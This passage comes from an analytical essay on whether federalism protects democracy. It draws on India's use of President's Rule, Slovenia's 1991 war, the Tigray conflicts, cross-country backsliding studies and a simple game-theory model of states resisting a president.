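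The court changed its approach in *S. R. Bommai v. Union of India* (1994). Bommai was chief minister of Karnataka in 1989 when the governor reported that he had lost his majority. The governor refused to let him prove otherwise by a vote in the assembly. Nine judges set the following limits:

1. Courts may examine whether relevant material supported the takeover and whether the government acted in bad faith.
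2. The assembly, and not the governor, normally decides whether a chief minister has a majority.
3. The national government should not dissolve the assembly until parliament has approved the takeover.
4. If the takeover was unlawful, a court may restore the dismissed government.

The judgment came too late to help Bommai, since Karnataka had already held new elections. It also allowed justified takeovers. Because the court considered secularism a basic feature of the constitution, it upheld the dismissal of three state governments led by the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) after a mob destroyed a mosque at Ayodhya in 1992.

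National governments have used Article 356 only about 30 times since. Party politics partly explains the decline, because most governments between 1989 and 2014 depended on regional parties that feared the power. They also needed approval from the upper house, where state assemblies elect most of the members. In 1999 a BJP-led government had to reverse its takeover of Bihar because it could not win a vote in the upper house.

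### What the BJP did after 2014

Narendra Modi led the BJP to a majority in the lower house in 2014, so he no longer needed regional partners. The table lists the main measures his government used against opposition-run states, and one power it inherited.

| Date | Method | What the national government did | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 1950 | Appointment | Chose governors, and recruited the senior police officers who serve the states | In 2020 West Bengal refused to release three officers whom the national government had recalled |
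| 2016 | Takeover | Imposed President's Rule on Arunachal Pradesh and Uttarakhand | Courts restored both governments |
| 2018–2019 | Abolition | Dissolved Jammu and Kashmir's assembly, then ended its statehood | Lawsuits, which failed in 2023 |
| 2021 | Parallel force | Let border forces search and arrest up to 50 km inside three states, two of them run by opponents, instead of 15 km | Opposition-run assemblies passed resolutions against it |
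| 2022 | Money | Stopped paying for West Bengal's rural jobs programme, alleging fraud | A court ordered payments to resume in 2025 |
| 2024 | Arrest | National investigators arrested two opposition leaders, one of them a serving chief minister | Courts later granted both bail |

Kaufman, Kelemen and Kolcak credit the Supreme Court with defeating both takeovers of 2016, though in Uttarakhand the state's high court struck down the takeover first. In Arunachal Pradesh the restored Congress government lasted only months. Nearly all the state's Congress legislators changed parties later that year, and by December they had joined the BJP.

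### The Kolkata standoff

India's national government has about a million people in its central armed police forces, roughly half as many as the states have in their police. The largest force, the Central Reserve Police Force, has more than 300,000 members and deals with riots and insurgents. The national government can therefore send large numbers of armed police into a state without using the army, though it usually does so at the state's request.

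Unlike these forces, the Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI), the national detective agency, needs a state's consent to work there. West Bengal, whose chief minister, Mamata Banerjee, was a leading critic of Modi, withdrew its general consent in November 2018, and by 2023 ten states had done the same. Once a state withdraws general consent, the CBI must ask its permission for each new case, unless a high court or the Supreme Court orders the investigation. Withdrawal does not affect cases the CBI has already opened.

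One of those was the collapse of Saradha, an investment scheme that had cost many small savers their money. The Supreme Court had given the case to the CBI in 2014. On 3 February 2019 about 40 CBI officers went to question the Kolkata police commissioner, Rajeev Kumar, at his home. City police stopped them, took several to a police station and later released them. Banerjee began a street protest in Kumar's defence that night, and central police moved in to guard the CBI's offices.

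Two days later the Supreme Court ordered Kumar to answer the CBI's questions in Shillong, the capital of another state, and barred the bureau from arresting him. Banerjee ended her protest, and Kumar went to Shillong. The home minister had told parliament that the episode might indicate a constitutional breakdown, the usual ground for President's Rule, but the government did not impose President's Rule. A general election was less than three months away, and the BJP had no majority in the upper house.

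Kolkata's police used counterforce for an evening. They won their commissioner protection from arrest, a better result than Peña's officers got, but both governments accepted the court's order. Banerjee may also have been using state police to obstruct a fraud inquiry close to her own party. The Supreme Court had ordered that inquiry, so the bureau's presence was hard to describe as simply a partisan raid.

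A similar clash occurred in January 2026. The Enforcement Directorate, a national agency that can investigate money laundering without a state's consent, searched the Kolkata office of a consultancy that worked for Banerjee's party. Banerjee arrived during the search and left with documents. State police opened cases against the agency's officers, but the Supreme Court suspended those cases a week later.

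### Jammu and Kashmir loses its statehood

Jammu and Kashmir was India's only Muslim-majority state. The BJP left the state's governing coalition in June 2018, and the nationally appointed governor took charge. In November, when rival parties said they could form a government, the governor dissolved the assembly. President's Rule followed in December.

Article 3 of India's constitution lets parliament redraw or divide a state after asking the state's assembly for its views, which are not binding. Since Jammu and Kashmir no longer had an assembly, parliament gave those views itself. In August 2019 parliament ended the state's special autonomy and divided it into two territories under national rule. The government had sent in thousands of extra troops and central police, cut telephone and internet connections, and detained local leaders, including former chief ministers.

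When Jammu and Kashmir was abolished as a state, its police did not have to choose between two governments, because they had already taken orders from the national government's appointee for more than a year. The national government defended the abolition as an answer to a separatist insurgency that had lasted three decades. A suicide bomber had killed 40 central police there in February 2019. But the national government already controlled the state, so it did not need to abolish the state to command the security forces.

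India's Supreme Court upheld the end of Jammu and Kashmir's autonomy in December 2023. It accepted the government's promise to restore statehood and so did not decide whether parliament could turn a whole state into a territory. Voters elected a new assembly in 2024, but the police continued to answer to the lieutenant governor, whom the national government appoints.

### Were these states too weak?

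The argument about institutional weakness fits Venezuela's finances and courts well, but not its police as closely. Peña had thousands of armed officers, many of whom rejected an imposed chief, and he won in the Supreme Court while it was still willing to rule against Chávez. But he could not make soldiers return his weapons.

India's states run most policing and employ twice as many officers as the central armed police. In Kolkata, state police could stop national detectives at a gate. But the states' weakness is that the national government can legally remove the people who give the police their orders, which the US federal government cannot do to American governors.

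Non-cooperation also had limits. States run by opposition parties refused to carry out the Citizenship Amendment Act of 2019, which gives some non-Muslim migrants an easier path to citizenship. In 2024 the national government issued rules that sent applications through its own website and committees, so it needed much less help from the states.

The evidence for political exposure is stronger. The BJP governed five states in 2013 and, alone or with partners, 21 of 29 by March 2018. In Caracas, a mayor friendly to the national government handed over the police. But national leaders had helped to create this exposure, so party control of the states is partly a result of backsliding as well as a cause. Venezuelan authorities disqualified more than 300 opposition candidates in 2008, and the constituent assembly cancelled Guanipa's victory in 2017. Russia's Vladimir Putin went further in 2004,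 when he replaced the election of governors with appointment.

Kaufman, Kelemen and Kolcak also compare only four countries. They find both weaknesses in Venezuela and India and much less of either in the United States and Brazil, so the comparison cannot show whether one weakness alone would be enough. They acknowledge other causes, including Venezuela's oil boom and the opposition's boycott of the 2005 legislative elections. Scholars disagree over whether India has stopped being a democracy.

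India's BJP lost its majority in 2024 and now depends on regional parties again. The national government next imposed President's Rule in February 2025, in Manipur, where the BJP itself governed and ethnic violence had continued for almost two years. It lasted nearly a year. This fits the theory that coalition partners protect opposition states, although one case in a troubled state is weak evidence.

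### The four questions in Venezuela and India

1. Who commands the force? Venezuela's mayors and governors commanded their police until the interior ministry installed its own directors. India's chief ministers command theirs, through senior officers whom the national government recruits.
2. Who may lawfully take it over? Venezuela's interior ministry can take over a force, and after the mid-2000s no independent court could stop it. India's national government can take over a whole state under Article 356, subject to parliament and the limits set in *Bommai*.
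3. Who pays for it and supplies it? Venezuelan states relied on national transfers for almost everything, and the Caracas mayor had no taxes of his own. Indian states pay their own police but also depend heavily on national transfers.
4. Whose obedience decided the outcome? In Caracas the soldiers' obedience to Chávez outweighed the police officers' loyalty to Peña. In Kolkata the police obeyed their commissioner, and then both governments obeyed the Supreme Court. In Jammu and Kashmir the national government had removed the elected ministers before anyone could ask the police to resist.

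## Slovenia 1991 and Tigray 2020–2022: when a state's force fights the national army

Separately commanded forces fought a national army in Slovenia in 1991 and in Tigray, a region of northern Ethiopia, from 2020 to 2022. Slovenia's war lasted ten days, killed fewer than a hundred people and ended with the army leaving. The war in Tigray killed hundreds of thousands, and the peace agreement required Tigray to disarm.

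### Yugoslavia's second army

Communist Yugoslavia was a federation of six republics, its equivalent of states. The Yugoslav People's Army answered to a collective presidency with members from the six republics and Serbia's two provinces. After the Soviet Union and its allies invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, Yugoslavia added a second force, the Territorial Defence, so that reservists could keep fighting if an invader defeated the army. Each republic organised its own Territorial Defence force. Republics, municipalities and firms paid most of the cost, and the weapons were stored in depots around the country.

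The Yugoslav army distrusted the arrangement, at least in Slovenia. The Slovenian historian Božo Repe writes in *Background of the Yugoslav "Night of the Long Knives"* that the army always suspected Slovenia of wanting its own army, like the partisan army that Yugoslavia had absorbed in 1945. By 1990 the ruling Communist party had fallen apart, and many people regarded the Yugoslav army as the last thing holding the country together, according to the historian Davor Marijan.

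Slovenia held its first multi-party elections in April 1990, and an anti-Communist coalition won. On 15 May, the day before the new government took office, an order went out to move the Territorial Defence's weapons into army depots. *The Manoeuvre Structure of National Protection and the Beginnings of Resistance* (2026), by the retired Slovenian general Alojz Šteiner, argues that the order had no proper basis in a decision of the presidency, which commanded the army.

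Most municipalities returned their weapons anyway and only some resisted, according to an account by Igor Bavčar, soon to be Slovenia's interior minister, published by times.si. The new defence minister, Janez Janša, banned further handovers on 17 May, and the republic's presidency under Milan Kučan agreed the next day, according to the broadcaster RTV Slovenija. Bavčar blames Kučan for reacting late, and Slovenians still argue over whether the delay amounted to treason. Most estimates put the share of weapons Slovenia kept at 30 to 40 per cent, although some accounts claim more than half.

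According to STA's *Thirtieth anniversary of precursor of the Slovenian army marked*, the local units that had refused became the core of a secret force founded on 17 May. Over the summer, Territorial Defence officers and police built a parallel chain of command that eventually covered about 21,000 people. In September, Slovenia amended its constitution to put the Territorial Defence under the republic's sole command, and then replaced the force's commander. On 4 October, the army occupied the old headquarters in Ljubljana, the capital, but the force was already taking orders from elsewhere.

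Over the next nine months, Slovenia bought portable anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles abroad, and radios from Britain. In March 1991 it stopped requiring its citizens to serve in the Yugoslav army and took over the recruitment records. That month the army's leaders asked the Yugoslav presidency for a state of emergency across the country, but did not get it. They had held part of the meeting in an army bunker to intimidate the presidency's members. According to Repe, the defence minister, Veljko Kadijević, had secretly flown to Moscow to ask for support but received none.

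### The ten-day war

Slovenia declared independence on 25 June 1991, a day earlier than the Yugoslav government expected. Slovenian officials took over the border posts, in many cases just by changing uniforms. The Yugoslav army's chief of staff wanted to remove the Slovenian government by force. Kadijević, the defence secretary, chose a limited operation to retake the borders and the main airport, and sent out about 2,000 soldiers, mostly conscripts.

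Judged by border crossings alone, the operation nearly succeeded. By midnight on 27 June the army held every crossing into Italy and all but three into Austria. But the Territorial Defence surrounded barracks, trapped tank columns behind barricades of lorries and shot down two helicopters, one of them unarmed, carrying bread and flown by a Slovenian.

Slovenia had about 35,000 Territorial Defence soldiers and 10,000 police, against about 22,000 Yugoslav army troops stationed there. Many of those troops had little reason to fight. Serbs and Montenegrins dominated the officer corps but made up less than a fifth of the ranks in that military district, while Albanians and Croats together made up half. Some conscripts thought they were on an exercise until they came under fire. Slovenian soldiers in the Yugoslav army deserted or changed sides, and the Territorial Defence took more weapons from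 captured depots.

About 45 Yugoslav soldiers and 19 members of the Slovenian forces died, along with six Slovenian civilians and a dozen foreigners. Slovenia captured more than 4,600 soldiers. The army agreed to a ceasefire on 3 July, and four days later the two sides and the European Community adopted a declaration that suspended Slovenia's independence for three months but left its forces in control. On 18 July the Yugoslav presidency decided to withdraw the army, according to The Slovenia Times' *Slovenia's Ten-Day War*. The last troops left in October.

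Military defeat only partly explains the withdrawal. On 30 June Kadijević proposed a full-scale invasion, but Borisav Jović, Serbia's member of the presidency, refused to support it. Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milošević, cared much more about Croatia, which had a Serb minority, than about Slovenia, which had almost none. Jović later said that letting Slovenia go made it easier to dictate terms to the Croats. The Territorial Defence therefore defeated a small operation and made a large one harder, but nobody knows how long it would have lasted against an army whose political leaders wanted to win.

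The comparison with Croatia suggests that the weapons still mattered a lot. The army had taken almost all the arms of Croatia's Territorial Defence in 1990, and the war there lasted until 1995. Croatia's Serb minority would have made that war longer in any case, so the weapons cannot explain the whole difference.

Slovenia also used its force to leave the federation, whereas Madison had in mind the states resisting together. Its departure removed one of the army's most persistent opponents from the Yugoslav presidency, and Croatia and Bosnia faced the army without Slovenia.

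### Tigray's war with the national government

The Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF) dominated Ethiopia's national government from 1991 until 2018, when Abiy Ahmed became prime minister and sidelined it, but it still governed Tigray. Ethiopia's constitution lets the regions run police forces, but by 2020 most regions had also built "special forces", paramilitary units with army-style weapons and no clear basis in the constitution. Common estimates put Tigray's special forces and militia at up to 250,000 people. Several retired national generals living in the region later commanded its troops.

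In 2020 the national government postponed elections because of the pandemic. Tigray held its own in September, and each side then called the other's government unlawful. On the night of 3 November Tigrayan forces attacked bases of the Northern Command, which guarded the border with Eritrea and held much of the national army's heavy weaponry. Some Tigrayan soldiers in the command helped the attackers. Bellingcat's *Are Emirati Armed Drones Supporting Ethiopia from an Eritrean Air Base?* (2020) reported that the national government accused the region of holding illegal elections and seizing a military base. A senior TPLF figure described the attack as self-defence against an imminent invasion.

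The raid left the army facing an enemy equipped with weapons the army had stockpiled for a war against Eritrea, according to Mitzer and Oliemans (2021) in *Iranian Mohajer-6 Drones Spotted In Ethiopia*.

National troops attacked from the south and Eritrean troops from the north. Special forces and militias from the neighbouring Amhara region joined in and took over western Tigray, which Amhara claims. Mekelle, Tigray's capital, fell on 28 November, and the regional leaders went into the mountains. In June 2021 their army, now called the Tigray Defence Forces, counter-attacked and retook Mekelle. It claimed to have killed 18,000 soldiers and captured more than 6,000. The number killed is unverified, but the army marched about 7,000 prisoners through the city.

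The Tigrayans then invaded Amhara and the region of Afar, partly to break a blockade that was starving Tigray. By November they were on the main road to Addis Ababa, the capital, and the government had declared a state of emergency. For a few weeks the Tigrayan force seemed likely to overthrow the national executive. In December the Tigrayans abandoned the offensive and withdrew to Tigray.

### How much the drones decided

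Abiy attributed the war's turn in his favor to the bravery of his troops. The Irish Times' *Foreign drones tip the balance in Ethiopia's civil war* credited foreign-supplied armed drones. Responsible Statecraft's *How foreign drone intervention and more turned tide for Abiy in Ethiopia* (2021) concluded that "a massive drone campaign", made possible by Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, had saved his government for the time being.

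The evidence about which drones flew, and when, is less clear. Bellingcat was examining claims about Emirati drones in the war's first month. Mitzer and Oliemans identified Iranian drones in August 2021, while the Tigrayans were still gaining ground. As late as January 2022, *War in Ethiopia armed drones could be again a gamechanger* (2022) reported that observers had documented Chinese and Iranian models but not sighted the Turkish TB2. That month, a strike on a school sheltering displaced people in Dedebit, Tigray, killed at least 56. The weapon was a small Turkish bomb that the TB2 carries.

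The timing gives some reason to doubt that drones alone reversed the war. Nadeem (2021), in *The weapons airlift that is fuelling Ethiopia's Tigray war*, described dozens of suspicious cargo flights from the Emirates, Turkey, Iran and elsewhere between July and November. In mid-November he asked why, after all these purchases, the national army still could not push the Tigrayans out of Amhara and Afar. The Tigrayans turned back within weeks of his article. Either the drones became effective only once enough were flying, or something else changed as well.

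The government also called up large numbers of volunteers, and fighters in Afar kept the Tigrayans from cutting the road to the port of Djibouti, which carries almost all of Ethiopia's trade. The Tigrayans' supply line now stretched over hundreds of kilometres of road, far from the mountains and the population that had hidden them. Trucks on those roads were easy targets, which is probably why the drones did so much damage.

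Ethiopia's drones cancelled Tigray's advantages in numbers and experience once Tigrayan forces had left the region, but they did not immediately remove its advantage in terrain. The national army stopped near Tigray's border in December 2021 and broke the region's defences only in autumn 2022, when it attacked again with large numbers of Eritrean infantry. A state that only wants to hold its own mountains may therefore resist drones for longer than one that has to march on the capital.

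Ethiopia's national government could buy drones abroad because it had diplomatic relations, foreign currency and airports, as national governments in other federations would. Tigray was landlocked and under blockade, so it could capture the army's old weapons but had no way to buy drones. Slovenia had been able to smuggle in missiles because it was next to Italy and Austria and the army had not yet closed Slovenia's borders. A national government could gain a similar advantage without foreign suppliers if it automated its enforcement and the states did not.

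### Pretoria and the end of the special forces

The national government and the TPLF signed a peace agreement in Pretoria, South Africa, on 2 November 2022. Tigray's fighters were to hand over their weapons, and the national army would enter Mekelle and take control of the region's airports and borders. In return, the national government promised to restore services and let aid in. An interim administration would replace the regional government elected in 2020 and run Tigray until new elections.

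Nobody counted the dead, because the government had cut Tigray's communications and kept out most journalists and aid workers. Researchers at Ghent University in Belgium put civilian deaths at up to 500,000, including people who died of hunger or lack of medical care, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Renewed fighting in northern Ethiopia effectively shatters 2022 peace deal* (2026). The Standard's *Ethiopia's Tigray rebels seize airports, clash with govt forces* gives the African Union's estimate as about 600,000. Other published estimates start below 200,000, and even the lowest are more than a thousand times Slovenia's death toll. The range is wide mainly because researchers have to estimate how many people would have died without the war.

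In April 2023 Abiy's government ordered the special forces of every region to join the national army or the police. Its war with Tigray's forces gave it an obvious reason to do so. But Amhara's special forces had fought on the government's side, and many people in Amhara expected Tigray to try to recover its western districts once those forces disarmed. Protests spread, and some special forces members took their weapons to the Fano, an Amhara militia that had also fought for the government. By August the Fano were in open rebellion. Drone strikes in Amhara have since killed more than 600 people.

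Tigray never fully disarmed, and the TPLF split. In May 2026 the faction that controlled the region reinstalled the council elected in 2020, pushed out the interim leader and made the wartime leader, Debretsion Gebremichael, president again. In September it formed an alliance with six other groups, including the Fano, to overthrow Abiy. On 23 September its fighters seized three airports. Who started the war is disputed, but national forces had launched several drone strikes on TPLF positions in the preceding days, according to Africa Confidential's *TPLF loses Mekelle, mountain war begins* (2026).

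This time the national army took Mekelle in eleven days. The Standard reports that Ethiopia had greatly increased its own production of military drones since the last war, so it depended less on foreign suppliers. Drones again only partly explain the outcome, because Tigrayans who had broken with the TPLF fought beside the army. One of their commanders told the Associated Press that his side was carrying out drone strikes, but the agency could not verify this (*Ethiopian commander reports drone strikes in Tigray as markets reopen*, 2026).

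A caretaker administration appointed by the national government now runs Mekelle. According to Mereja's *Who controls Tigray?*, its legal basis is a permission the upper house of parliament gave in 2020, and most of its leaders are former TPLF members. At the end of November 2026 the army was still fighting near the Eritrean border and had taken a town ten kilometres from it, according to allAfrica's *L'armée fédérale se rapproche toujours plus de la frontière avec l'Érythrée* (2026). Analysts quoted in UA.News' *Federal forces seize Tigray cities, but fighting continues* disagree about whether the TPLF can manage more than a small guerrilla campaign.

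### Holding weapons and holding title

In May 1990 Slovenia's claim to command the Territorial Defence was weak. The force's own officers were passing on the Yugoslav army's order to hand over its weapons, and the constitutional amendment giving Slovenia command came four months later. The amendment mattered only because some depots had not handed over their weapons. In Caracas in 2002, by contrast, the mayor won a court ruling returning the Metropolitan Police to him, but the force had lost many of its weapons. Tigray's special forces had little legal basis, yet they fought the national army for two years.

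Legal authority over a force still matters because it establishes whom soldiers should obey, and Slovenia's leaders changed the constitution so that their troops would be acting lawfully. But nobody can rearm a force in the middle of a crisis, even if a court can quickly confirm a governor's authority over it. This is discouraging for American governors because Washington owns or pays for most of the National Guard's heavy equipment.

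The decisive choices about weapons also came before the fighting, and relatively minor officials made them. In May 1990, a few dozen people with the keys to Slovenian depots had to decide whether to obey an order that looked official, and most obeyed. Slovenia's check relied on the minority who refused, so it too depended on whether individuals obeyed orders, although the importance of their choices became clear only a year later.

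### Why a strong state force can bring on a war

Madison argued that state forces would deter the national government, but they can also lead to war. If a state's force is growing, or is about to come under hostile leaders, the national government will do better to disarm it now than to face it later. The state's leaders can see this and may strike before they lose their weapons. Both sides can reason this way without either wanting a war.

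The order of 15 May 1990 fits the first half of the pattern, since it went out the day before the new Slovenian government could have stopped it. The attack on the Northern Command fits the second half, if the TPLF's account of its motives is honest. That account deserves some suspicion, because the TPLF had other reasons to want the weapons and its leaders had ruled the whole country for 27 years. In 2023 the government's attempt to remove the danger permanently helped start the rebellion in Amhara.

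A force strong enough to stop the national army can also be used to attack others. Tigray's troops defended a region under siege, but they also invaded two neighbouring regions, and UN investigators found that all sides had committed grave abuses. Other regions' forces did not restrain the national executive, and Amhara's helped it in order to gain land.

Disarming a state's force does not guarantee peace. The Yugoslav army also took most of the weapons of Bosnia's Territorial Defence in 1990, and the war that began there in 1992 killed about 100,000 people. After what Eritrean and Amhara forces did to civilians in 2020, Tigrayans have good reason not to rely on a promise from Addis Ababa. Two wars are also weak evidence of how often such forces lead to war, because a comparison of wars leaves out the federations where state and national forces coexisted peacefully.

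Still, a state that withholds its police from a national programme it opposes risks lawsuits and lost grants, while one that builds an army to resist the national government risks a war in which most of the dead are its own people. Slovenia escaped with few losses largely because Serbia's leaders did not want to keep it, and a governor planning to resist could not count on a president being as willing to let the state go.

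### The four questions in Slovenia and Tigray

1. Who commands the force? Slovenia's Territorial Defence answered partly to the Yugoslav army until the republic took sole command in September 1990. Tigray's regional government commanded its special forces, and the TPLF's leaders went on commanding the army that grew out of them.
2. Who may lawfully take it over? Both national governments claimed the right to disarm the force. The order to Slovenia lacked the Yugoslav presidency's approval, while in Ethiopia the Pretoria agreement made Tigray's disarmament a term of peace.
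3. Who pays for it and supplies it? Slovenia and its municipalities paid for most of the Territorial Defence and bought missiles abroad. Tigray took much of its heavy weaponry from the national army and could not replace what it lost.
4. Whose obedience decided the outcome? In Slovenia, the depot staff who refused to hand over weapons in 1990, and then Jović, who refused to approve an invasion. In Ethiopia no refusal stopped the war. The national army kept fighting, and when one foreign government hesitated to sell drones, there were others to ask.

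## What cross-country studies and theory say

Historians write more about confrontations like those in Slovenia and Tigray than about federations whose leaders never tried to seize power, so dramatic cases are a poor guide to how often federalism protects a democracy. Political scientists have therefore compared large numbers of democracies and modelled what a president and the states would do if each followed its own interests.

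### Whether federations backslide less often

The most direct test is the statistical part of *Federalism and Democratic Backsliding in Comparative Perspective*. Kaufman, Kelemen and Kolcak used scores from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project that asks experts to rate each country's political institutions. Their sample included countries that scored at least 0.5 out of 1 on V-Dem's index of electoral democracy for eight consecutive years. Between 1974 and 2021, 105 countries qualified, 18 of them federal.

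The three researchers then identified the backsliders by looking for countries whose score on V-Dem's liberal democracy index, which also covers independent courts and checks on the executive, had fallen significantly below an earlier peak. They kept the 21 countries that at least two other democracy indices also showed to be in decline.

| | Federal democracies | Unitary democracies |
|---|---|---|
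| In the sample | 18 | 87 |
| Backslid | 4 (22%) | 17 (20%) |
| Backsliders that fell into autocracy | 2 (50%) | 9 (53%) |

A country counted as having fallen into autocracy if its electoral score dropped below 0.5. Federations did no better on either measure. Their declines were somewhat deeper and faster on average, but those differences could be due to chance. The researchers also found no significant relationship when they replaced the federal label with a more detailed index of regional authority.

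But eighteen federations are too few to rule out a large effect. Even if only one had backslid (under 6 per cent, against 20 per cent of unitary countries), the difference would not have been significant on the test that Kaufman, Kelemen and Kolcak used. It would have been significant only if no federation had backslid.

The figures for autocracy are even weaker, because the federal figure covers just four countries, two of which, Venezuela and India, count as autocracies. Some scholars think India is still a democracy, and counting it as one would cut the federal figure from 50 to 25 per cent.

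The comparison in the table also does not control for other differences between countries. India adopted federalism partly to hold together an ethnically divided population, and democracy may be harder to sustain in such a country under any constitution. If many federations started with that disadvantage, the averages could hide a real benefit of federalism. The data end in 2021, before Donald Trump's second presidency.

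Kaufman and colleagues had not expected a general effect. They think federalism can harm democracy as well as protect it, so its average effect could be close to zero even if it matters a great deal in particular countries. They also quote the political scientist Jenna Bednar's warning that federations vary too much for a yes-or-no variable to capture. The finding is a good reason to doubt that a federal constitution protects democracy by itself, but it doesn't show that federalism never helps.

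### What an opposition governor is worth

Michel's doctoral dissertation, *The Subnational Roots of Democratic Stability* (2024), examined who holds regional and local office instead of whether a country is federal. This gave him many more cases, because most unitary democracies also elect mayors or regional leaders. He collected regional and local election results from 84 democracies between 1990 and 2021, covering about three-quarters of all the years in which democracies held such elections.

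Michel expected opposition governors and mayors to restrain a national leader mainly through ordinary politics. Holding these offices gives a party budgets, jobs to hand out and publicity, which help it in the next national election. It also gives the party's members of parliament hope, so they are less likely to drift towards the government and more willing to challenge it. A leader finds it harder to use the state against his opponents if some of the officials who must carry out his orders belong to the opposition.

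Michel's first analysis followed the same countries over time and adjusted for income, inflation, the opposition's seats in parliament and other factors. Oversight of the national executive increased after elections in which opposition parties gained regional or local offices. Executives also violated the constitution less where the opposition held more of these offices. The increase in oversight came from legislatures, not courts, according to his summary for the Midwest Political Science Association. It remained when he excluded federations and countries with two-chamber parliaments, where state governments might influence the national upper house directly.

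A popular opposition will probably win more governorships and also resist the president more effectively, even if holding governorships doesn't help it resist. Michel therefore studied very close races, which are largely decided by luck, in 18 Latin American democracies. Opposition parties that narrowly won the top office in a state received a vote share there 12 to 17 percentage points higher in the next national legislative election than parties that had narrowly lost. The office itself makes a large difference, though part of the gap may come from losing parties declining, since they have fewer jobs and less publicity to offer.

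The close races show that governorships win votes, but not that they keep a president within the constitution. For that claim, Michel relies on weaker evidence from following countries over time. It is weaker because gaining offices and facing less oversight can have the same underlying cause, such as a leader who rigs local elections. In Michel's data, leaders' parties tended to hold more of these offices in weaker democracies, mainly the unitary ones.

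He also found less mass protest in defence of democracy where the opposition held more offices. He considers this healthy because parties with a stake in the system fight through elections and legislatures. But public anger did more than Minnesota's governor to end the federal operation in Minneapolis, so an opposition that relies on its office-holders may lose a useful source of pressure.

The dissertation and a paper based on it have won prizes, but Prof. Julian Michel's staff profile at Hong Kong Baptist University lists no journal version of the study.

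### Delay, punishment and the number of friendly states

The constitutional scholars Tom Ginsburg and Aziz Huq argued that the US Constitution guards well against a sudden coup but poorly against slow democratic erosion. Landau and colleagues replied in March 2020 that this overlooked the states. State courts, police and election offices are not free of politics, but they are spread across so many governments that a president would have to capture them one by one.

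The presidential election eight months later tested part of this argument. Before the vote, according to Kaufman and colleagues, Republicans controlled both the governorship and the legislature in 22 states, which had 219 of the 270 electoral votes needed to win. After Trump lost, he and his allies filed 62 lawsuits, most in state courts, and lost 61. Republican-affiliated judges rejected his claims nearly two-thirds of the time. In Georgia, Brad Raffensperger, the Republican in charge of the state's elections, refused Trump's request to "find" 11,780 votes.

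Raffensperger's refusal depended on who held the office, because another Republican in his job might have agreed. But Trump would have had to overturn the results in at least three of the six states he was contesting, and Democrats held important offices in several of them. Federalism increased the number of officials who had to give way. This is the best evidence for Landau and colleagues' theory, though it concerns only elections and courts. State police and prosecutors, who are also part of the theory, had little to do in 2020.

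The law professor James Gardner is much less hopeful. In *Can Federalism Protect Subnational Liberal Democracy from Central Authoritarianism?* (*Publius*, 2026), he argues that a federation whose members disagree about democracy itself is likely to suffer escalating conflict. He finds that states often resist an authoritarian national government, but that the government tends to punish and suppress them. He thinks the most likely result, in federal and unitary countries alike, is competitive authoritarianism, in which elections continue on terms that favour the ruler. He does not rule out successful resistance in particular cases.

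Gardner gave more of his reasoning in an earlier essay for Eurac Research, *Can Federalism Protect Subnational Units from National Authoritarianism*. In a democratic federation, states influence the national government through an upper chamber, independent courts and contacts within political parties. An authoritarian government closes these routes. States can then only withhold cooperation, defy orders or try to secede, which are more dangerous when nothing restrains the national government's use of force.

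Because he found few modern examples, Gardner examined empires from Persia and Rome to Spain and Britain, which generally allowed their provinces autonomy only on matters the centre did not care about. His modern comparison is Hong Kong, where he describes the national government gradually suppressing local democracy. He also expects trouble from within liberal states, where a political minority may welcome national intervention that would give it power. He suggests that how hard the national government pushes would depend on its aims, since a ruler interested mainly in money might leave California alone, while one with an ideology would not.

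Empires and Hong Kong are imperfect comparisons. Rome's provinces did not help choose the emperor, Hong Kong belongs to a one-party state that was never a federation, and in both cases the national government was already authoritarian. Landau and colleagues consider an earlier stage, when courts still work and the president could still lose an election. They claim that federalism gives voters more time, while Gardner denies that it offers much lasting protection, and both could be right. The important disagreement is whether voters would use that time to remove the leader before he closed the routes Gardner lists.

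European evidence supports Gardner on punishment. Begadze's *Playbook of Subnational Illiberalism* (2022) examines how the governments of Hungary, Poland and Turkey treated local governments that the opposition had won in 2018 and 2019. The national governments abused their supervisory powers, made local governments financially vulnerable and moved decisions to the centre. Rafał Trzaskowski, the mayor of Warsaw, complained that "they're taking away our prerogatives, they're taking away our money" (quoted in Ntounias, *Power of the Purse*, 2026). But punishing opposition cities does not guarantee that a government will stay in office. Poland's ruling party lost its majority in the 2023 election while Trzaskowski was still mayor.

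There is some evidence that local democracy does not always decline when national democracy does. In *Multilevel Regime Decoupling*, Pérez Sandoval looked for episodes in which elections became freer at one level and less free at the other. Such episodes made up 20 per cent of changes in the 1990s, 29 per cent in the following decade and 43 per cent from 2010 to 2022. In South Africa, national elections deteriorated while local ones improved slightly, and in the United States, national elections recovered after Trump's first term while state-level constraints on voting increased. But the quality of national and local elections was still closely correlated in 2022, at 0.89, where 1 is a perfect match. Democratic states under an undemocratic national government therefore seem possible, but large gaps between the two levels are uncommon.

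Kaufman and colleagues take a middle position, in which resistance depends on strong states and on enough of them being outside the leader's control. These conditions fit the four countries they studied, but they do not say how many states are enough, so it is hard to predict whether a particular federation will resist. *Federalism as a Tool of Autocratic Consolidation*, an IACL-AIDC Blog post by the editors of a volume of nine country studies, adds a condition that no constitution can guarantee, a supportive political culture. Russia's 1993 constitution gave its regions an upper chamber and their own powers, but many regional leaders used their freedom to rule as autocrats.

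### A president and two states

The theory of self-enforcing federalism helps explain why nobody can name a fixed number of states. In 1997 the political scientist Barry Weingast modelled a ruler facing two groups of citizens who could stop him only by acting together. Rui de Figueiredo and Weingast later applied similar reasoning to federations. The version below uses one president, two states (A and B), and invented numbers.

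Each state begins with powers worth 8 points to it. If the president encroaches on a state's powers, he takes 3 of its points for himself. Each state then decides whether to resist, without knowing what the other will do. A state that resists loses 1 point, which represents lawsuits, lost grants and danger to its officials. The encroachment fails only if both states resist, and the president then loses 4 points. If he encroaches on both states at once, the results are as follows.

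| | B resists | B gives way |
|---|---|---|
| A resists | A 7, B 7, president −4 | A 4, B 5, president +6 |
| A gives way | A 5, B 4, president +6 | A 5, B 5, president +6 |

Two of these outcomes are stable. If both states resist, each has 7 points and would fall to 5 by giving way. If both give way, each has 5 and would fall to 4 by resisting alone. The same two governors, under the same constitution, could therefore stop the president or let him succeed, depending on what each expects the other to do.

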